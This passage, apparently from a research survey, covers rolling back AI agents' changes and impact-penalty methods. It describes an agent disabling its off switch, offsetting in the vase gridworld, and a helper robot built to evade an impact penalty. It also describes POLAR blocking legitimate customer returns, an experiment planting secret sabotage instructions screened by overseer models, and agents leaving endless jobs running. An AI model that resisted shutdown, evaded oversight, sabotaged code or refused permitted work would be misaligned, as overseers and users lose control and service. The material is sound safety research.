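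GoEX can undo changes to files and databases in two ways. Versioning preserves the old state, either by saving files in Git (a program that records versions of files) or by leaving a database change unfinished until the user accepts it. With reversal, the model writes a second command that should undo the first, and GoEX tests both in a container. Versioning gives stronger guarantees but has more overhead and can make other database users wait. Reversal avoids the wait but relies on the model, which also helps write the test, so one misunderstanding could make both the undo command and its test wrong.

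### What a checkpoint restores

A file-level snapshot saves the files in a project. A disk-level snapshot saves a whole disk volume, including installed packages and other files outside the project. Neither saves running processes. A whole-machine snapshot saves those and the contents of memory, as well as the disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the overhead of these methods.

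| Method | Files | Running processes | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git copy of a project | yes | no | 100 ms to 1 s | 100 ms to 1 s |
| Disk snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | yes | no | 10 to 100 ms | 10 ms to 1 s |
| Whole-machine snapshot (E2B) | yes | yes | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | yes | yes | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed. In tests on software-repair tasks, an average step changed about 12% of the agent's process memory and 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and puts later changes in a new layer on top, so going back means switching layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the process and starts a new process from that copy. Saving and restoring took 1% to 2% of the total time with DeltaBox, compared with 39% to 51% on the systems Dong and colleagues compared it with. They built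 it for agents that try many solutions and undo the bad ones within minutes, not for owners who discover a problem a week later.

An owner needs to revert an agent's files and processes together. Suppose the owner restores a folder to its state before the `watch.log` loop began but leaves the loop running. The restore deletes `watch.log`, the most visible sign of the loop, but the disk keeps filling because the loop still has the file open.

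A whole-machine snapshot avoids this only if it was taken before the loop started. Restoring a later one brings the loop back. E2B can start several sandboxes from a single snapshot, according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), and each would then run its own copy of the loop. E2B also keeps snapshots until someone deletes them, with no default limit on their age or number, so the snapshots themselves can accumulate.

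A snapshot can't undo changes made outside the machine it was taken from. Restoring the DN42 agent's sandbox to its state in the first hour would have left every rented machine running.

### What the rewind button leaves out

Coding agents can usually undo much less than a whole-machine snapshot can. Li and colleagues report that the checkpoints documented for the agents they examined rewind code and conversation.

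Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt but tracks only edits made with its own file tools. According to Anthropic, rewinding does not undo file changes made by shell commands or most edits by subagents (helper agents). A shell command writes `watch.log`, so a rewind would leave it in place. OpenCode, another coding agent, compares the project folder before and after each step, which lets it restore some files that shell commands changed. But according to OpenCode's *Undo*, the feature does not reverse changes to databases, services, processes or network resources.

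Rewinding a session can make an agent lose track of a process it started. When a user undoes a request, OpenCode hides the messages that followed it, and the next prompt removes them from the session's active history. If one of those messages started a background loop, the loop keeps running, but the agent no longer has the text that mentioned it. It is safer to stop background work before rewinding.

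Some agents leave this feature off by default. Gemini CLI can save a project before its file tools make a change, but Google's *Checkpointing* explains that users have to enable this. Hermes can also save before certain destructive shell commands, such as `rm`, but Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that the feature is off by default because most users never roll back and the snapshots take up space. An earlier version had no working clean-up, so its store of snapshots "would grow without bound". Hermes takes no checkpoints at all when the agent works in a container.

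Users may discover other gaps only when they try to undo something. Tabnine warns that its agent's checkpointing fails silently if Git is missing. Replit, a service for building and hosting apps, can restore a project's development database, but only if the user selects that option. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback does not automatically restore the production database, which holds the live app's data. Vaughan (2026) reported in *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* that Codex CLI had no production-ready undo in April. OpenAI had tried an experimental command and removed it.

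### Holding changes back until a check

A transaction groups several steps so that they all take effect or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's whole task. The task commits, making its changes final, only if it meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back the intermediate changes or compensates for them.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. While the agent works, Cordon makes local changes in a separate copy of the files and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It then checks the task as a whole. If the task passes, Cordon applies the changes and sends the messages. Otherwise, it discards both.

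Checking an agent's steps together can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may pass on the secret. In a test on 45 workflows designed to break a policy, Cordon stopped all 45 before they committed, while methods adapted from existing defences stopped 14. Rolling back took about 4 milliseconds. The test covered breaches such as leaks, so it doesn't show whether Cordon would detect a background job that never ends.

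Some actions can't wait in an outbox. For example, an agent that books a flight needs the airline's confirmation before it can choose a hotel. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats actions differently depending on how easy they are to reverse. It makes reservations immediately and cancels them if a later step fails, but holds the confirmation email until the whole booking has succeeded.

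In a test on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving anything behind. Most of the other methods completed at most two, but one that simply restored a checkpoint and replayed the work completed 16, so this test shows no real advantage over it. Atomix differs in how it handles emails, which restoring a checkpoint cannot recall. In a separate test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 valid ones. Developers have to label each tool correctly for this to work, because if they label email as reversible, Atomix sends it immediately.

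Transactions suit short tasks better than jobs that run for weeks. An email that waits ten days for the rest of a job to finish is useless, so each run of a scheduled job has to commit separately. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that a transaction cover one phase of work rather than a whole long-running workflow. To undo a run that has already committed, the owner has to compensate for its outside effects.

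A transaction could still help when an agent first creates a job. Atomix lets developers add their own check before a commit, and an owner could use it to reject any crontab line or background process with no end date. Mohammadi and colleagues did not test such a check, and it would work only if the software detected that a shell command was creating a schedule.

### Cancelling, refunding and correcting

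A compensating action does not restore the old state. Cancelling a hotel room may leave the user with a fee, and people who read an announcement will still remember it after it is withdrawn. Outside services also set the terms for reversing a change, because the agent does not own their records.

Systems differ in when they prepare these actions. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes SagaLLM (2025) as writing a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, then running those actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS (2026), which repairs cloud services, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken, and a separate agent undoes them. Reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent opened a cloud account and then put a database in it, closing the account first could prevent anyone from exporting the data.

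For ordinary web services, GoEX looks up the opposite of each action in a table. If the table has no entry, the model suggests one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model "to be wrong at most once". That risk is reasonable for a chat message but not for a bank transfer, so developers can fill in the table by hand and restrict the agent to actions listed there.

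Few systems offer a way to undo an agent's changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. It also recommends linking every outside effect to the records that led to it. Without such links, an owner who discovers a mistaken instruction cannot tell which payments or messages followed from it.

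### Grading an action before it runs

If a system can determine in advance how hard each action is to reverse, it can allow the easily reversed ones and ask about the rest. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of reversibility.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | nothing, because the call changes no outside state | reading a file | act |
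| R1 | restoring an exact saved state that no outsider has seen | editing a private file after saving a copy | act, then tell the user |
| R2 | a known further action at a limited cost | a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3 | a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | changing who can access a system | ask every time |
| R4 | impossible | sending a confidential file to outsiders | never act without approval |

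To classify a call, the program looks up the tool in a registry. Each entry gives a class for the tool's broadest effect, and some have rules that assign a different class to particular inputs. The program applies the first rule that matches. If a tool isn't in the registry, the program can use descriptions from the tool's maker, provided the owner trusts them. A tool described as read-only then gets R0, a destructive local tool gets R3, and a tool that reaches outside systems or has no usable description gets R4.

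An owner can lower some calls to R1 by saving the earlier state first. If the save fails, the call keeps its original class. Calls that disclose information stay at R4, because people still know what they have read after a backup is restored.

The classes depend heavily on human judgment. The registry covers 536 tools, and its developers drafted it with help from AI. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, and agreed with the registry on 75. In 67 of the 73 disagreements, Sufi rated the action as harder to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi caution that the comparison does not measure accuracy. Many of the differences came from assumptions about, for example, whether an outsider might have seen a change or who would have to repair it.

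Their experiments also show why an exact restore can be the wrong goal. In one, an agent edited a file and someone later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the later work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original with both sets of changes, removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In another experiment, deleting a database table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. A check for an exact restore would have passed, because the database matched its state before the agent acted.

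### How POLAR scores a way back

POLAR, a system built by Kang and colleagues, searches for a way to undo each action that would change something before the action is taken. It relies on a hand-written list of relations between actions, grouped by type. T1 marks an action that exactly reverses another. T2 marks one that works only under a condition, such as before a deadline. T3 marks one that compensates for another with some loss. T4 marks actions that permanently use something up, and T5 marks actions with effects outside the system.

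POLAR scores each undo step from 0 to 1. A T1 step scores *w*, the author's confidence in the relation. A T2 step also scores *w* if its condition holds, and otherwise 0. A T3 step scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the loss, so a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 give 0.855. T4 and T5 steps always score 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete undo sequence.

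Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the four weaker models, airline scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two stronger models did worse on airline tasks, and five of the six models did worse on shop tasks. gpt-oss-120B had the largest drop, from 0.455 to 0.213. In the shop, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request.

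The airline gains may have come from blocking actions in general. Kang and colleagues also ran a version that could use only T1 relations. The airline list has no T1 relations, so this version refused nearly every change, yet its score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for full POLAR in the same tests. The scores also measure task completion rather than harm prevented.

Scoring by the weakest step works poorly for recurring jobs because it ignores repetition. Forty cancellations, each with a small fee, score 0.855, the same as one. Scheduled jobs can also be misjudged by a system that checks only the crontab. It would give a new line a high score because deleting the line exactly reverses adding it. If the command in that line sends emails, the line should be scored as sending emails many times.

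### A sync job found after ten days

Suppose a user asks an agent to share a report folder with four colleagues during a review. The agent schedules an hourly job that copies changes both ways between the user's folder and a shared online folder. Every evening, the job also emails each colleague a list of changes. The review ends after three days, but the job keeps running until the user finds it on the tenth day, after that evening's emails have gone out.

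By then it has sent 40 emails, 12 during the review and 28 after it. It has also replaced six of the user's files with a colleague's versions and uploaded a draft budget that the user added on the fifth day. Meanwhile, the user has done useful work on 30 other files in the folder. The user's computer takes a snapshot every night.

| What the job changed | Way back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The crontab | delete the line | nothing |
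| Six files on the user's computer | restore them from a snapshot | any text written and overwritten between two snapshots is lost |
| The uploaded budget | delete the shared copy | colleagues may have downloaded or read it |
| 28 unwanted emails | send each colleague one correction | they have read the emails and may have acted on them |

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) classes sending an email as destructive for the reason in the last row. Sending it only adds a message to the mailbox, but the recipients have read it.

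The user needs to delete the crontab line before restoring anything. Otherwise, the next hourly run could copy the restored files to the shared folder and replace the colleagues' newer versions. The user should then save the current state, in case the repair goes wrong, and restore only the six files. Rolling back the whole folder to the first day would destroy ten days of work on the other 30 files and undo changes from the review itself, which the user wanted.

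Undo features differ in how they treat changes made after a snapshot. In mid-2026, the rewind in GitHub's Copilot CLI reverted the entire workspace, including the user's own edits, and deleted any files created since the snapshot. Hermes records what its file tools write and, when rolling back, skips any file that no longer matches that record. Changes made by a sync script run by cron would not appear in the record, so Hermes would treat them as the user's own and keep them. If the user chose a full restore, it would overwrite everyone's changes.

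Delay makes every part of the repair harder. If the user had found the job on the fourth evening, there would have been four unwanted emails and no uploaded budget. Hermes also deletes old snapshots, keeping up to 20 for each project by default. If an hourly job saved one before every run, the last copy from before the job, which the owner most wants to recover, would be gone in less than a day. Having the job expire on schedule limits all of this damage, including damage that can't be undone.

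### Whether undo makes people careless

People who can reverse mistakes may take less care to avoid them. Some companies present this as a benefit. Replit promotes "fearless experimentation", and Cline's *Checkpoints* suggests that users can let its coding agent "move fast" instead of reviewing each change, because mistakes then have almost no consequences. It also recommends checkpoints as a safeguard for users who approve edits and commands automatically.

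Cline's argument is reasonable for files in a project, but an agent with automatic approval can also run commands whose effects no file snapshot covers. For example, an agent might make 100 mistakes, of which 90 change files and ten send wrong emails. A user who reviews every action and catches 80% of each kind lets through 18 bad file changes and two wrong emails. A user who stops reviewing and relies on undo might reverse all 90 file changes, but all ten emails go out. Relying on undo then reduces lasting mistakes from 20 to ten but increases wrong emails from two to ten.

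Patil and colleagues would answer that their proposal also limits the agent's access in advance where an action can't be undone. They also accept that checking the result, as one does by tasting a cake, is not always best. For an audit report, it can be better to check how someone produced it. They argue for a design and did not study how people behave once they have an undo button.

If users have to review everything, they may soon approve requests without reading them, as with frequent lease renewals. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, it would have triggered 1,904 approval requests. With undo, a system can stop asking for approval of changes to private files while still asking about emails, payments and access.

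Checking afterwards also works less well for scheduled jobs than for single actions, because a job can produce good results at first and cause problems later. The sync job did what the user wanted for three days, so a check on the first evening would have found nothing wrong. The user therefore also needed a reminder to look again when the review ended.

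## Impact measures and effects that arrive late

Besides undoing an agent's changes afterward, researchers have tried to make agents prefer smaller changes from the start. They use an impact measure, a number for how much an agent's actions change the world, as a penalty or a limit. Most of this work predates language-model agents and concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A process left running is hard to capture with these measures because it changes almost nothing when the agent starts it.

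### A penalty for changing the world

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but could not list everything else the robot might damage. People who ask an agent to watch a file have the same difficulty, since few would think to tell it not to fill the disk.

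Amodei and colleagues suggested either penalizing change in general, so that the agent would look for the least disruptive way to reach its goal, or giving the agent a fixed impact budget. They expected side effects to be harmful on average because a room's current state often reflects what people want.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea as a formula:

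*U* = *u* − *μR*

Here *u* measures how well the AI does its task, *R* measures its impact, and *μ* sets how heavily impact counts. The AI tries to maximize *U*. Armstrong and Levinstein capped *u* but not *R*, so that success at the task could never outweigh an enormous impact. They had very powerful systems in mind, such as one that filters spam by shutting down the internet.

Defining *R* is difficult because every action changes the world in some way, if only by moving a few atoms. One proposal, "twenty billion questions", uses a huge number of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is then the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of answers. An AI could hardly take over the world without changing some of these facts, but a log filling one laptop would change none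 of them, so the measure would detect the log only if it included questions about the laptop.

### What to compare the world with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact measure into a baseline, which is the state of the world used for comparison, and a deviation, which is the distance from that baseline. At each step, the agent receives

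*r* − *βd*(*s*; *s*′)

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* is the deviation and *β* is the weight. With a suitable weight, an agent would break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large and there is no other way to earn it. It would not break a vase to save a few steps.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but using it gives an agent a reason to prevent changes that other people want. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it.

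The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt and break. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the intact vase counts as a change as long as it survives. The agent takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back so that it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

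*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, the penalty for rescuing the vase applies once, when the agent rescues it, and putting the vase back does not reduce the penalty.

The baselines also differ in how they treat a job that the agent started yesterday and left running.

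| Baseline | Comparison | Main weakness | Yesterday's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world before the agent began | resists changes made by others | still counts as a change |
| Inaction | the world now if the agent had never acted | offsetting | still counts as a change |
| Stepwise inaction | the world now if the agent had skipped its latest action | misses late effects | no longer counts |

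### Relative reachability and attainable utility

An early way to measure deviation was to check whether the agent could still return to the baseline. This treats all irreversible changes alike, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

Relative reachability instead counts how many possible states of the world have become harder to reach:

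*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*x*</sub> max(reach(*s*′; *x*) − reach(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *x*. The term reach(*s*; *x*) is the expected value of *γ*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of steps from *s* to *x* by the best route and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With *γ* at 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90, and one the agent can never reach scores 0. Because of the maximum with 0, the penalty counts only losses of reachability. Without discounting, an action that puts a quarter of all states permanently out of reach has a penalty of 0.25.

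Attainable utility preservation, the measure in *Conservative Agency*, uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of test goals, which need have nothing to do with the task, and the penalty is the change in how well the agent could pursue them:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)|

*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn for test goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

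*r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · penalty(*s*, *a*)/scale(*s*)

where *λ* is the weight and scale(*s*) is the sum of the values for doing nothing, which makes the units cancel out. Suppose two test goals are worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and 8 and 7 if it takes some action. The penalty is 2 + 1 = 3 and the scale is 16, so with *λ* at 1 the action costs the agent about 0.19.

The vertical bars mean that gains are penalized as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, and would receive no penalty if only losses counted. They also argued that damage tends to affect many goals at once. Broken factory equipment, for example, makes almost any product harder to make, so protecting arbitrary goals will often protect the one the designer forgot to specify.

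### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Researchers first tested these measures in gridworlds, small puzzles in which an agent moves between squares. Turner and colleagues used five, in which the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet meant to reach someone.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
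|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, all changes | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

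The choice of baseline explains many of the results in this table. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their design choices. Krakovna and colleagues later found that both measures, combined with stepwise inaction, worked well in the sushi and vase worlds and in a crate puzzle. Random test goals worked surprisingly well. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, but five were enough to prevent side effects.

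SafeLife is a much larger test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die according to simple rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, concluded that both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single test goal, which a small neural network derived from random exploration. They compared it with PPO, a standard training method, with no penalty. The side-effect score was the difference between the green cells at the end of a game and those that would have been there without the agent, so it also counted effects that took time to develop.

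| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28% | higher |
| Removing patterns | about 75% | similar |
| Building among more fragile cells | 63% | lower |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty, for any cell that differed from its starting state, led to fewer side effects in the second and third tasks, where little changed unless the agent changed it. In the last task, it usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward. A computer running other people's programs is more like the last task.

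### A job that fills the disk

Suppose a machine has 20 gigabytes free and an agent starts a job that adds 0.5 gigabytes a day to a log. The impact measure uses ten separate test goals, which are to store a file of 2 gigabytes, one of 4, and so on up to 20. Each goal is worth 1 if the file would fit and 0 if not, and the penalty is the share of goals that the log makes impossible.

Right after the agent starts the job, the log is empty and all ten files still fit, so the penalty is zero. Once the log has a few lines, the largest file no longer fits, but the penalty is only 0.1.

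If nobody intervenes, after thirty days the log has taken up 15 gigabytes and left 5 free. Only the 2- and 4-gigabyte files still fit. The agent can no longer achieve eight of its ten goals, so the penalty is 0.8.

However, both measures score what the agent could achieve by acting as well as possible from then on. An agent that wanted to store 20 gigabytes would first delete the job and its log to make room. If the deletion takes one step and the discount factor is 0.996, the default in *Conservative Agency*, each goal's value drops only from 1 to 0.996. The penalty is again near zero, even when the comparison is made 30 days ahead, because the agent could still delete the log on day 30.

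The assumption makes sense in a gridworld, where the agent sees the whole world at every step and would notice the job. A language-model agent in a new session may have permission to delete the job but not know that it exists. For work that continues after a session ends, it is safer to project what will happen if nobody intervenes.

That projection also gives the agent a reason to include a stopping condition. If the same job ends after seven days, it leaves a 3.5-gigabyte log, which rules out only the 18- and 20-gigabyte files. With a reward of 1 for doing what the user asked and a weight of 1, the endless job scores 0.2 and the seven-day job scores 0.8. Deleting the log at the end would raise the seven-day job's score to 1.

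But a backup that the user wants to keep gets the same 0.8 penalty as the forgotten job if it also writes 0.5 gigabytes a day. With any weight above 1.25, the agent would do nothing rather than set up either one.

### How far ahead to look

Turner and colleagues encountered the delay problem in an example where the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the off switch. The only test goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down.

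They addressed this with inaction rollouts, which simulate doing nothing for several steps after each choice. In one branch the agent has disabled the switch and is still running, and in the other it has shut down. With a rollout to the ninth step, the agent left the switch alone. A version without rollouts failed the same test unless *λ* was above 1, and at that weight the agent never finished any task that ended when it reached a goal.

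Rollouts work for the off switch because a shutdown is final. For the log, they also need a rule that nobody deletes it at the end, and the result then depends on the day chosen for the comparison.

| Days ahead | Free space | Goals lost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 GB | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 16.5 GB | 2 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 5 GB | 8 | 0.8 |
| 40 | none | 10 | 1 |

A comparison at a single step misses everything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore average over the whole future:

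(1 − *γ*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *γ*<sup>*k*</sup> *V*(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>)

where *s*<sub>*k*</sub> is the state after *k* more steps of doing nothing, *V* is its value for one goal, and the sum starts at *k* = 0. The penalty compares this average with the same average for the baseline. No single date matters any more, but the discount factor does. If each step is a day and nobody deletes the log, the disk job's penalty is 0.83 with a discount factor of 0.99, 0.26 with 0.9, and 0.05 with 0.5.

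The length of a step matters just as much. A factor of 0.996 halves the weight of an effect every 173 steps. If an agent takes a step every minute, an effect three hours away counts for less than half as much as an immediate one, and an effect a month away counts for almost nothing.

Rollouts also reduce the penalty for further damage once the future is already bad. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. Similarly, if the disk job is already running and the agent starts a second one like it, the two jobs fill the disk by day 20. But at 30 days the first job alone would have left only two goals, so the second job adds a penalty of 0.2, and a third would add none. An agent that starts a new monitor every morning would therefore receive a smaller and smaller penalty for each one,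 even though their accumulation fills the disk.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better definition of inaction for the car, such as following the road, though they admit that such a default is hard to define for tasks in general. On a computer, a reasonable default might be a machine on which every job without an owner has expired. Each new monitor would then receive the full penalty.

### When undoing something is the right thing to do

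Offsetting is bad in the vase example, but an owner wants the agent to offset a leftover process by stopping it. Under the inaction baseline, the process counts as a change until somebody stops it, so the agent still has a reason to clean up.

The stepwise inaction baseline removes that reason. Once the job is running, leaving it alone counts as doing nothing, so the penalty is always zero. Stopping the job is a change, and in a 30-day projection without later intervention, stopping it right after it starts restores eight goals. If gains count as well as losses, the agent receives a penalty of 0.8 for starting the job and another 0.8 for stopping it.

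Penalizing only losses would let the agent clean up without penalty, but in the gridworld results the agent also disables its off switch without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalizing all changes can hinder useful ones.

They found that one combination, undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses, avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the measure doesn't penalize it and the agent has nothing to offset. But this measure would also ignore a growing log for as long as the agent could delete it.

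No baseline can distinguish a rescued vase from a forgotten log, because the difference depends on what the user wanted. When an agent creates a job, it could record whether the job is the result the user asked for or only a means to it. It could then clean up the jobs that were only a means and leave the rest.

### A helper that acts while its maker does nothing

Armstrong later raised a different objection: an agent could build a helper to do the disruptive work. In his example, an agent in a gridworld assembles a second robot. It programs the robot to help or hinder it if it ever pursues one of the test goals, just enough to keep that goal's value unchanged. Otherwise, the robot does what the agent built it to do. Building the robot changes none of the values, so it carries no penalty. The agent then does nothing, which also carries no penalty, while the robot acts without restriction.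 According to *Appendix*, a post about how such a helper could become powerful, the helper would have many ways to hold its maker's scores steady, and the approach also works with the inaction baseline.

A background loop is a much simpler helper. It isn't designed to evade a penalty, and the agent that made it may have no reason to want that. But the penalty comes out the same, because the loop keeps working while the agent does nothing, as Ash's two scripts did after it reported "Setup Complete!" The sync job that sent 28 unwanted emails would likewise have added nothing to the agent's penalty on the days it sent them.

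One response is to choose an impact measure that does not depend on who acts. Twenty billion questions compares the state of the world, so a change made by the helper counts as much as one made by the agent. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline also holds up in Armstrong's analysis. Attainable utility preservation is more vulnerable because it measures what one agent could do.

Measuring the helper's abilities as well would close the gap only if the measure could identify helpers. Armstrong notes that a helper could be as simple as a boulder rolling across the grid, which has no choices to measure. Penalizing everyone's abilities instead would give the agent a reason to stop people from getting better at things.

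Turner published a revised measure on 27 February 2020, three days after Armstrong's fullest account of the problem. The new measure uses the agent's own task as the test goal, to discourage the agent from gaining power. Critics objected that it no longer protected against ordinary side effects and had been tested only in a gridworld about shutdown.

Helpers are easier to identify on a single machine than one would expect from the theory, because a penalty could count all the resources used by the agent's control group (cgroup). That count would still leave out cron jobs and rented machines.

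### What carries over to language-model agents

Relative reachability needs a list of possible states and a way to tell which one the world is in. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact version is impractical beyond gridworlds because it compares every pair of states, and a billion states make a billion billion pairs. An agent with a shell also sees only what its commands print, which leaves out most of the files, services and people it can affect.

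Declared effects could supply some of this missing information. Kovalenko and Redchych give every tool a "footprint", a list of the resources it reads and writes. A program can then check, for example, whether an agent read a calendar entry before changing it, without knowing the state of everything else. This suits a tool that updates one entry but helps much less with a shell, whose footprint could be the whole machine. A footprint also does not show how long a command will keep writing to the resources it lists.

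Attainable utility preservation needs a value for each test goal. In the gridworlds, the agent learned these values over thousands of practice runs, which an owner cannot repeat on a working computer. Simple arithmetic is enough for a disk. A harness could measure a new log after ten minutes, find that it had grown by 3.5 megabytes, and calculate that 20 gigabytes of free space would last about 40 days. There is no similar way to calculate how 28 unwanted emails would affect a colleague's trust.

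The penalty's weight is the hardest part to transfer. For each combination of penalty and gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that gave the best score for safe behaviour, which was hidden from the agent. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious at a weight of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights. An owner setting up an agent has no hidden score to help choose the weight, and would learn that it was too low only after something had gone wrong.

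### Calibrating the weight during use

Overman and Bayati (2026) built a version of attainable utility preservation that language models can use in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They wanted to remove three weaknesses of the original: it needs values for the test goals, has no principled way to choose the weight, and gives no guarantee about how often things go wrong.

In their system, the agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each one is. One of them is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. A panel of overseers, which can be smaller and weaker models, then scores every proposal. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and the default's:

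Δ(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>)|

Here *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score from overseer *i* and *a*<sub>0</sub> is the default. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus *λ*Δ.

Suppose an agent has to watch `report.csv` and ten overseers rate the safety of its three options from 0 to 1.

| Option | Usefulness | Average safety score | Penalty |
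|---|---|---|---|
| Endless loop | 1.0 | 0.3 | 6 |
| One-hour script | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ask the user how long to watch (default) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

If all ten overseers agree on these scores, the system picks the loop when *λ* is below 0.04, the script when it is between 0.04 and 0.5, and the question when it is higher.

The system adjusts *λ* after every action:

new *λ* = *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*)

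The loss *ℓ* is 0 if nothing went wrong and up to 1 if something did, *α* is the failure rate the owner will accept, and *η* sets the size of the adjustments. With *η* at 0.3 and *α* at 5%, a failure raises *λ* by 0.285 and a success lowers it by 0.015, so 19 successes cancel one failure.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first *n* actions is at most

*α* + ((*λ*<sub>max</sub> − *λ*<sub>0</sub>)/*η* + 1)/*n*

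where *λ*<sub>0</sub> is the starting weight and *λ*<sub>max</sub> is a weight high enough that the system always picks the default. The second part shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The proof works for any sequence of situations, even a hostile one, provided the default never causes a loss and the overseers' scores always separate it from the alternatives.

They tested the system on 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, using a small, a medium and a large number of steps. When writing the large-effort patch, it had a 50% chance of receiving secret instructions to insert a security flaw. The small-effort patch was the default. Ten overseers, all running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

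| Policy | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the small-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
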